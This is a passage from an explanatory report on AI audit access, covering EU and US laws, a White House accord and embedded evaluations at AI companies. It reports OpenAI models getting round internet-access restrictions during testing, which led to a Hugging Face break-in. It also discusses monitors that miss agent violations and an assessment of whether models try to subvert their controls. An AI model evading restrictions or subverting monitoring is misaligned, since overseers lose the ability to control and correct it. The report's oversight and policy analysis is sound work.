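| Records without the six least important details | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Synthetic records | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A result outside the range can still lead to the right conclusion. If a model strongly favours one group, an auditor will usually notice even if she gets the size of the gap wrong. Small gaps are easier to misread. When the reoffending model flagged Black people 7 percentage points more often than white people, it appeared harsher on white people in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of samples of 500.

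Synthetic records, which a program invents to resemble the real ones, were the most misleading. They consistently made gaps look smaller, and those from one program, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal whether the real gap was large or small. Missing details also tended to hide large gaps. Auditors may not know that anything is missing, because they often have no list of the details the model uses.

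The noisy totals worked much better. For each group, the auditor received only the counts of each kind of correct and incorrect prediction, with a little random noise added to protect individuals. Lowering a setting called ε (epsilon) increases the noise. At ε = 0.5, the setting used in the table, the noise changed each count by an average of 2 people, which hardly matters in a group of thousands. At ε = 0.05, the average change was 20 people, and the share of results in range fell to 63% for the reoffending model and 73% for the insurance model.

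Even a few totals can be useful evidence. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only totals when it examined the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and they served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But an auditor can't use totals to find out why a model treats groups differently, so Zaccour and colleagues recommend giving auditors individual records as well as publishing totals. The experiment also assumed that the totals were correct before the noise was added, which an auditor who sees nothing else cannot check.

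### Checking the channel

Whoever controls an auditor's access to evidence can influence what the auditor sees. Microsoft chose the files on the laptop, and a company that calculates its own totals can leave out a month with unfavorable figures, by mistake or on purpose. NIST avoids much of the problem by running the tests itself, but the developer still decides which program to send.

An auditor therefore needs some way, outside the company's control, to check the channel. She can look for something she already knows should be there. For example, if a customer has shown her a complaint he sent to the company, she can search the company's incident log for it. If it is missing, she has reason to doubt the rest of the log. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing confidential documents with the company's public statements, and giving employees a protected way to report that something is missing.

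An auditor's checks on whether the evidence is complete work better if the company can't predict them, so a contract that requires her to submit every search for approval would defeat most of them. If she accepts such terms, she should say in her report that she relied on the company's word that the evidence was complete.

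## The access that laws and official agreements give AI auditors

An auditor who has only a contract must accept whatever access the company offers or turn down the work. A law can require the company to open its files, offices or models to the auditor. EU laws set out several such rights in some detail. In the United States, most laws on advanced AI instead require companies to publish reports, and the few that require an outside audit give the auditor much weaker rights of access.

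### Large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. These services use AI to rank posts, recommend videos and find illegal content, so their auditors have to examine AI systems.

Article 37 makes each of these companies pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, which include assessing the risks that its service poses to elections and to children. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions, orally or in writing. It may not hamper or unduly influence the audit. A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2023 requires the auditor to reach reasonable assurance,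 the higher of the two levels that accountants use, and allows experiments on the company's algorithms.

An auditor who wants to know whether a video app recommends extreme dieting videos to teenagers can ask for the company's risk assessment, data on what the app showed to teenage accounts, and the results of internal tests. She can also question the engineers who designed the recommendation system. If the documents describe a filter for such videos, she can go to the office and ask someone to show her that it is switched on.

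The company chooses its auditor, as in a financial audit. It may not choose a firm that sold it related consulting services in the previous year or has done its DSA audits for more than ten years in a row. The fee may not depend on the audit's result.

If the company refuses to open a database, the auditor cannot force it to, but she must explain in her report what she could not audit and why. The company may remove confidential passages from the public version, though the Commission receives the full report. Obstructing the audit breaks the DSA, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for doing so.

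Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the public got no conclusion from them on the duties most in doubt, even though auditors had a right of access to "all relevant data". The missing opinions do not prove that platforms kept auditors out, since the auditors may not have wanted to prejudge an official investigation.

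Article 40 of the DSA gives academic researchers access to platforms' data if a national regulator has vetted them. Researchers can choose their own questions, as long as these concern the systemic risks that the DSA covers, and must publish their results free of charge. They apply to the regulator, which sends the request to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if handing them over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The article does not give researchers a right to enter the company's offices.

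The article also covers publicly visible platform data, such as posts, which researchers need to collect in bulk. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The Commission has the widest access. Article 69 lets its officials enter and search a platform's premises, much as they do in competition cases, and require staff to explain the company's algorithms and data handling. Article 72 lets it order a platform to provide access to databases and algorithms without a visit. The Commission may use outside auditors and experts in either case. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and preserve documents about future changes to the system, and requested access to some of X's technical interfaces. A company that refuses an inspection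 or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover, and daily penalties until it complies.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that recognise faces, choose job applicants or assess borrowers. A *notified body* checks some of these systems before they go on sale. It is usually a private company that a member state has authorised to certify products, and the system's provider pays it.

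Under Annex VII, a notified body's assessors start with the technical documentation. If they need the training and test data, they get full access to it, remotely where appropriate. If the provider's tests do not satisfy them, they must run their own. They can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, and they must give reasons. The provider must also let them into the places where it designs, develops and tests the system, so that they can check its quality management.

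This order will work less well for problems that leave no sign in the documents or the tests, such as a hidden trigger in a face recognition model. The assessor must first show that the ordinary evidence is not good enough, which will be hard if every test result looks fine.

A provider that refuses access gets no certificate and cannot legally sell a system that needs one. If it gives the notified body misleading information, it also risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover, whichever is higher.

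Notified bodies do not assess most high-risk systems. Providers of hiring and credit tools check their own compliance, and providers of biometric systems can do the same if they fully apply the EU's official standards. If the rules for a medical device or another regulated product require an outside check, the assessors have the same access to the data of the AI inside it and, as a last resort, to the model.

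The first outsider with a right to inspect a hiring tool will therefore be a government official. Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and checks based on the documents and data have proved insufficient. General EU rules on product checks let them inspect premises without warning and buy products under a false name. But nobody has to involve them before the tool goes on sale, so they may inspect it only after an applicant has complained.

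The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until the duties apply, assessors and officials have little opportunity to use the access rights that depend on them.

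### General-purpose models in the EU

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to assess a company's compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the company's model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

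Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act do not mention premises. The Commission can ask for a company's incident logs, but the company's staff will search for them and send what they find, as they would after an information request in a cartel case. Under the DSA, the Commission can send its own staff to a social network's premises. Under Articles 91 and 92, if a company uses a dangerous model only internally, the Commission must rely on what the company sends and on the Commission's own tests of the model.

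The AI Act does not require an independent audit of companies that make general-purpose models. The nearest equivalent is in the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A company is exempt if its new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

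Appendix 3 also calls for adequate access, time and computing power for the people who test a model. Adequate access can include the model's internal signals and a version with fewer safeguards. An evaluator who thinks a week of API access is too little can complain. However, the company makes its commitment to the Commission, so the code gives her no right to more. Meta declined to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to its models.

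### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023. Employers may not screen candidates with such a tool unless it has been audited, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor may not have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the company that sells the tool.

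The law gives the auditor no right of access. Since she only has to calculate selection or scoring rates, she may receive a spreadsheet of past applicants and never see the tool. If the employer has too few records, she can use data from other employers that use the same tool, or test data, as long as the published summary explains where the test data came from.

The law requires the employer to have an audit, but the software company often holds the records. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people working under the law and found that auditors had enormous difficulty getting data from both employers and software companies. An auditor who gets no data can refuse to produce a report. The employer would then break the law by using the tool, though it could look for another auditor who asks for less.

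The risk of being caught is small, and the fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. The city agency that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to their December 2025 report. An employer can also skip the audit if it decides its tool is outside the law's narrow definition, and outsiders can't easily check that decision.

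### Yearly audits in Illinois

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed ten days before the legislature passed the bill, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. An auditor checks whether the developer has complied. The first audits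 are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the size threshold if that is later.

Under the amendment, the auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may require her to read the materials on its premises. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the signed Act also gives the auditor the necessary materials but requires her to follow the developer's security protocols.

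The amendment's "on-premise review" amounts to reading-room access, like that in the lawsuits over training data, rather than premises access. The clause does not list a right to enter other parts of the building, interview staff or query a model.

How much this matters depends on the meaning of "materials". Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an alarm will sound if one of its AI agents tries to disable the monitoring software. The auditor can read the alarm's design and the incident reports, but she would need the live system to test the alarm. A log probably counts as material and a live system may, but an engineer's memory of last month's false alarms does not, at least in ordinary English. The list in the clause is open-ended, so she could argue for more, but it names nobody to settle the dispute during the audit.

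The auditor also has to write a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to run them. This could be difficult because the auditor has no stated right to talk to those staff. Developers have reason to allow interviews if they want a good report, but a developer with something to hide may prefer to answer only in writing.

The reporting terms are better. The auditor must describe her methods and the kind of information she reviewed, so a careful reader could notice if she never tested a model. Unlike an auditor under the DSA, she does not have to list what the developer refused to show her. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It makes the redactions itself, but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

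A developer that withholds necessary materials breaks the law. Penalties go up to $3 million per violation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary on the website of the software reseller Carahsoft. That is at most 0.6% of the revenue of any company the audit duty covers. The fine for a single violation would be less than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate the most thorough audits cost, so the state's attention and bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine.

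### Other US states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but need not give them any particular kind of access. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts California's reliance on developers' own documents with the independent verification that Illinois requires.

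The law protects some employees who report dangers to the authorities, and a company that publishes false statements or fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company leaves an incident out of its reports, the state may learn of it from an employee but not from an auditor, because the law does not provide for one.

Accounts differ on whether New York's law requires an independent audit. Capitol News Illinois reported that the law required a single audit, when a developer first became large enough to be covered. But DLA Piper calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, and Cooley groups the amended New York law with laws that rely on disclosure. Under either account, New York does not require a yearly audit, as Illinois does.

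Other states have first addressed who may audit AI. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes two complementary California laws. One calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and the other creates a public register and bans anyone who is not on it from auditing AI. Virginia has directed a legislative commission to study whether the state should license auditors. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, writes that auditors need access to developers' internal systems. A licence can help a company tell a competent auditor from an impostor, but it does not oblige the company to give the auditor access.

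### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

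1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The second layer is a first-party audit, and the third is a third-party audit of the same controls. The internal team can presumably use company accounts, read logs and talk to engineers in person. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, do not guarantee the outside auditor any of this access. Because a company can choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator", it could also hire someone who only tests a model through an API and who could say little about controls inside the company.

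On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first meeting of the board committee. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary.

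The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are meant to audit against are due. They may also be unsure what their job is. Under the September accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) quotes the December White House statement, in which the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean testing models, watching them continuously or reading reports about them, and each would require different access. Stan lists no date for granting that access.

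Developers face no penalty for refusing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing its accord with the developers. Trump called the accord morally binding and said it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord leaves open turning its steps into law later.

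In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune commentary, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but her objection is sound. It also applies to access. One company could give its auditor an account on its internal systems and another could give its auditor a slide presentation, and both would have hired an auditor by 31 December.

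The federal government has also prepared a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. It was ready by 1 August 2026, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. At that time, nobody outside the process could tell what access the reviewers would have.

### Where the duty to be audited exceeds the right of access

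The table compares the main instruments. The EU's high-risk rules and the Illinois audits are still to come.

| Instrument | Who may look | At what | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 | Auditor hired by the platform | Relevant data and premises; answers to questions | Auditor reports the gap; fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| DSA, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Data for an approved study | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
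| DSA, Articles 69 and 72 | European Commission and its experts | Premises, records, databases, algorithms | Fine of up to 1% of turnover; national authorities help with entry |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Notified body | Documents, data, premises; the model as a last resort | No certificate |
| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documents, data; source code as a last resort | Fines; removal from sale |
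| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission and its experts | Documents; the model, including source code | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Local Law 144 | Auditor, usually hired by the employer or vendor | No stated right | No valid audit; small fines if the employer uses the tool anyway |
| Illinois Act | Auditor hired by the developer | "Materials reasonably necessary" | Up to $3 million per violation |
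| California SB 53 | No outside auditor | Companies' own reports | Up to $1 million for failing to report |
| White House accord | Auditor or evaluator hired by the company | No stated right | No penalty |

The mismatch is clearest in New York City's Local Law 144 and the White House accord, which call for companies to have an audit but don't require them to show the auditor anything in particular. This does less harm in New York, where the auditor answers a narrow question about selection rates. A complete and accurate spreadsheet would be enough for that, though she has no right to check that it is complete or accurate. An auditor under the accord has to judge whether a company can control some of the world's most capable AI models, which she can't do from a spreadsheet. Her access will depend entirely on the contract she signs.

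Illinois comes closer to matching the two. Its auditors will have a legal claim to a developer's written procedures, but the developer can dispute whether the law also entitles them to the logs, interviews and tests that would show whether staff follow those procedures. The legislature could remove most of the doubt by borrowing from Article 37 of the DSA, which requires companies to give auditors access to data and premises and to answer their questions, and requires auditors to report what they could not examine.

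In the EU, the Commission has a strong right to inspect general-purpose AI models, but no law requires an independent auditor to do so every year. If Commission officials are busy or lack the skills, they may not use that right on a company for years, and the code of practice only partly fills the gap. An EU auditor of a video app currently has a firmer right to see how the app recommends dieting videos than any outside auditor has to see how an AI company monitors its most capable models.

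## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The yearly audits in Illinois do not start until 2028. Until then, evaluators in the United States who want to see how an AI company controls its most capable models have to negotiate access with the company. During 2026, some of them gained access to company offices this way.

### Embedded assessment and access parity

Charnock and colleagues worked out the idea of an embedded assessment in September 2026. In such an assessment, independent evaluators get access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working on its premises. Charnock and colleagues propose a standard of access parity, under which an evaluator should be able to see what the company's own employees see when they do similar risk assessments, or what its senior alignment researchers see. (Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers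 intend.) For example, if an employee who checks the monitoring can open the alarm log without asking anyone, the evaluator should be able to as well.

US nuclear power plants have worked under a similar rule for decades. A federal regulation cited by Charnock and colleagues requires plant operators to give the government's resident inspectors rent-free offices and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

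Charnock and colleagues describe three sources of information for evaluators. The first is infrastructure, which includes monitoring systems, training environments, internal models and the sandboxes, or closed environments, where a company tests those models. The second is staff, who can give interviews, demonstrate their tools, or let evaluators into meetings and message channels. The third is documents, such as test results, incident reports and logs of what AI agents have done.

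Suppose a company says that someone reviews every serious alarm within an hour. The evaluator can read the policy and the alarm log, set off a test alarm on a Saturday night, and ask the engineer on duty how they responded. The engineer may say that most alarms are false and that the team closes some without reading them. In the log, those alarms would look the same as the ones someone investigated.

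Under the proposal, the company can refuse a request, but it needs a specific reason and should tell the evaluator what it is. Giving the evaluator the same access as a comparable employee is less useful in a secretive company, where even the employee who checks the monitoring may not know about every system that needs monitoring. The company also has some freedom to decide which employee counts as comparable.

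### Why the evaluators work on site

Many employees of AI companies can work from home, so evaluators could in principle have the same access remotely. Charnock and colleagues accept this but prefer that evaluators work in the company's office, partly for security. A remote evaluator needs login details that work over the internet, and an attacker could steal them from her organisation's network. On site, she can use a company computer in a locked room, so the company can safely show her more.

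Another reason is that a remote evaluator may have to work with a copy of an internal system. She would struggle to verify that the copy matches the original, especially because companies keep retraining their models and changing the tools and permissions around them.

Evaluators on site can also follow up a surprising result by speaking in person with the engineer who built the system. Employees may tell them things in conversation that they have not raised with management. Charnock and colleagues list this candour as a risk to the company as well as a benefit, because engineers may mention unreleased products as well as ignored warnings.

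A secure remote connection to the live system would solve much of the problem with copies, but it could not replace chance conversations. Those conversations are the best reason for evaluators to work on site, though they help only if the company lets evaluators talk freely with staff.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a special investigation after any serious incident. Until that is feasible, they would accept periodic reviews whose length can change as questions come up. They want a senior employee responsible for safety to be accountable for the company's response, and evaluators to take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In the longer run, they want a government body to hear the worst cases that the company has not dealt with.

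The proposal would give companies a narrow right to redact, which does not cover findings that are merely unfavourable. It also mentions an exit clause as one option for reassuring nervous companies, which could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. That would defeat the purpose of limiting redactions, since a company would have most reason to withdraw when the findings were bad.

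### The first two engagements

In March 2026, METR sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to test some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. The evaluator found previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring, which shows that an outsider with a few weeks' access can find faults in a live safety system that insiders had missed. Because one person tested only some of the systems, the assessment cannot show how good the company's monitoring was overall.

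The second engagement was the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which began when OpenAI's models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, sent three people to OpenAI for six days in July and August to investigate seven agreed questions.

The investigators could not query the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from data sets that OpenAI had prepared, so they had to ask how the company had put them together. They also asked for a fuller set of transcripts because the first set had limitations. Evaluators could have sent such questions by email, but Charnock and colleagues expect people on site to get answers more easily, particularly about sensitive material.

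The investigation could explain some of what the models did, but it did not check OpenAI's safeguards as a whole. It covered seven questions in six days, which left little time to find others. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators already working inside a company when an incident occurs could start sooner, because they would know its systems and have signed the necessary agreements.

### The pledges of September 2026

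The Hugging Face incident strengthened the case for having outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Outside evaluators had usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

Charnock and colleagues report that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an ongoing arrangement instead of a single visit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

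Outsiders quickly asked for details. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published its own minimum conditions. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments might "not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions about new models.

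OpenAI also published terms on 22 September, naming four areas that it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Under one principle, the company gets time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. Security researchers often accept such a delay because attackers could exploit a flaw that is made public before it is repaired. But the delay needs a deadline, or the company can postpone an embarrassing report by taking longer to fix the problem.

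METR has continued to do much of the outside evaluation at Anthropic. In November, METR published an assessment of how far the company uses AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this assessment prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its own successors. Such an assessment requires information about a company's internal work, because a model's answers do not show how much of its development other models did.

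### Negotiations over what evaluators may publish

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who knew about the talks as saying that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

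These people said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed letting company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

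Unnamed sources may describe an opening demand as if it were final, and a report could give away company secrets. But it is hard to separate those secrets from an evaluator's findings. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

For example, an evaluator might want to report that a monitoring system missed 30 of 100 staged violations because it reads only some of the agents' transcripts. The company could reasonably ask her not to say which transcripts the system reads. If the company also removed the figure of 30, readers would learn only that the system was imperfect, which they probably already assumed.

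A company employee who watches the evaluators can stop them from copying files, but he will also learn which problems they suspect, and other employees may be less frank in front of him. In the lawsuit over training data, the publishers' experts had a better arrangement because Microsoft's staff had to stay outside the room.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company said the four organisations would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, saved versions of models, and conversations with engineers. What each organisation gets depends on its task.

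Apollo has the broadest assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They are to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on later models. The work covers four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

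1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their controls.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

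The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. NPR reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

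Financial auditors also have to find other evidence for what managers tell them, so it is reasonable to ask Apollo to do the same. But financial auditors usually have a right to the documents that would provide that evidence, while Apollo has to rely on records that OpenAI chooses to show it, or ask OpenAI.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining how well the company's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. The lab takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each team member. The table compares the agreement with the proposal by Charnock and colleagues.

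| Term | Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks; both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
| Access | Same as comparable employees | A handful of models, with full chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
| Further requests | Company must have a specific reason to refuse | OpenAI decides |
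| Public reports | Detailed, at least quarterly | A final report with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Narrow right to remove sensitive information | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unresolved disputes | Board or other oversight body; later, government | OpenAI executives; board's Safety and Security Committee |

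Transluce will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but cannot publish the results. This is a serious gap, because the risks of internal use were a main reason for letting evaluators in. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will read the unredacted findings, but everyone else will have to judge the company's internal models from results on its public ones.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and will be able to sample saved versions of the model, transcripts of the model's training and tests, and records from the monitoring system. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.

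Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work. In auditing terms, it is closer to a first-party check than a third-party audit.

Critics said the four agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI might be retreating from the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments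 under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. A company trying something new has good reason to start with a pilot, but OpenAI did not need an industry standard to keep Altman's promise, because it already knows what its own employees can see.

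### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks continued. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

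Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, and too little to assess the four claims. Apollo had accepted the pilot knowing it was limited. It had already said that the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

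The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Chen referred to "initial" access, so OpenAI may have meant to start with a small part of one model's training and add more later. The November announcement promised "selected" models, training checkpoints and data for the first stage, which gave OpenAI considerable discretion. But if Meinke described the offer correctly, it was narrower than the announcement, which referred to more than one model and included monitoring systems and flagged behaviour as well as training.

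The difference matters more for some claims than for others. Apollo could learn whether one part of one model's training rewarded subversion by examining that part alone. But it could not assess the third claim, about whether OpenAI's models had attempted subversion during internal use, without the logs of that use. The talks were still going on in early December.

### A desk without the records

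AI companies can let evaluators work on their premises without giving them the evidence they need, and can also provide that evidence remotely. METR and Redwood worked in OpenAI's offices but could not query the model they were investigating. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR remote access to their most capable internal models. They also shared the models' full chains of thought and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

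Engineers at a software company do much of their work in code, documents and messages, so an evaluator without access to Slack may not learn that staff in the same office are discussing a failing monitor. OpenAI could fairly object that its messages also contain personal matters and secrets about unrelated products. It could address this by opening only the channels in which staff discuss monitoring and incidents, which would give the evaluator roughly the same access as the monitoring team.

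The rule about approved employees removes another advantage of being on site, the chance to hear about problems privately from staff. The engineer who most wants to tell an evaluator about a problem may not be on the list because nobody thought to include him, and if he used the formal procedure, the company would learn that he had come forward.

Apollo and Transluce both won the right to describe their limits publicly. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether Transluce examined a topic and found no problem or had no chance to examine it. This is similar to a financial auditor's duty to report a scope limitation, but these evaluators have no rule for when missing evidence is serious enough that they should give no conclusion at all.

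If OpenAI declines to show Transluce the results of a particular test and Transluce reports the refusal, readers will know that the test exists but not whether the model passed. The right to report refusals is still useful in negotiations because a refusal now brings the company some bad publicity. Meinke's complaint drew press coverage and a public answer from OpenAI's head of research before Apollo had published any findings.

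### Whether embedded evaluators stay independent

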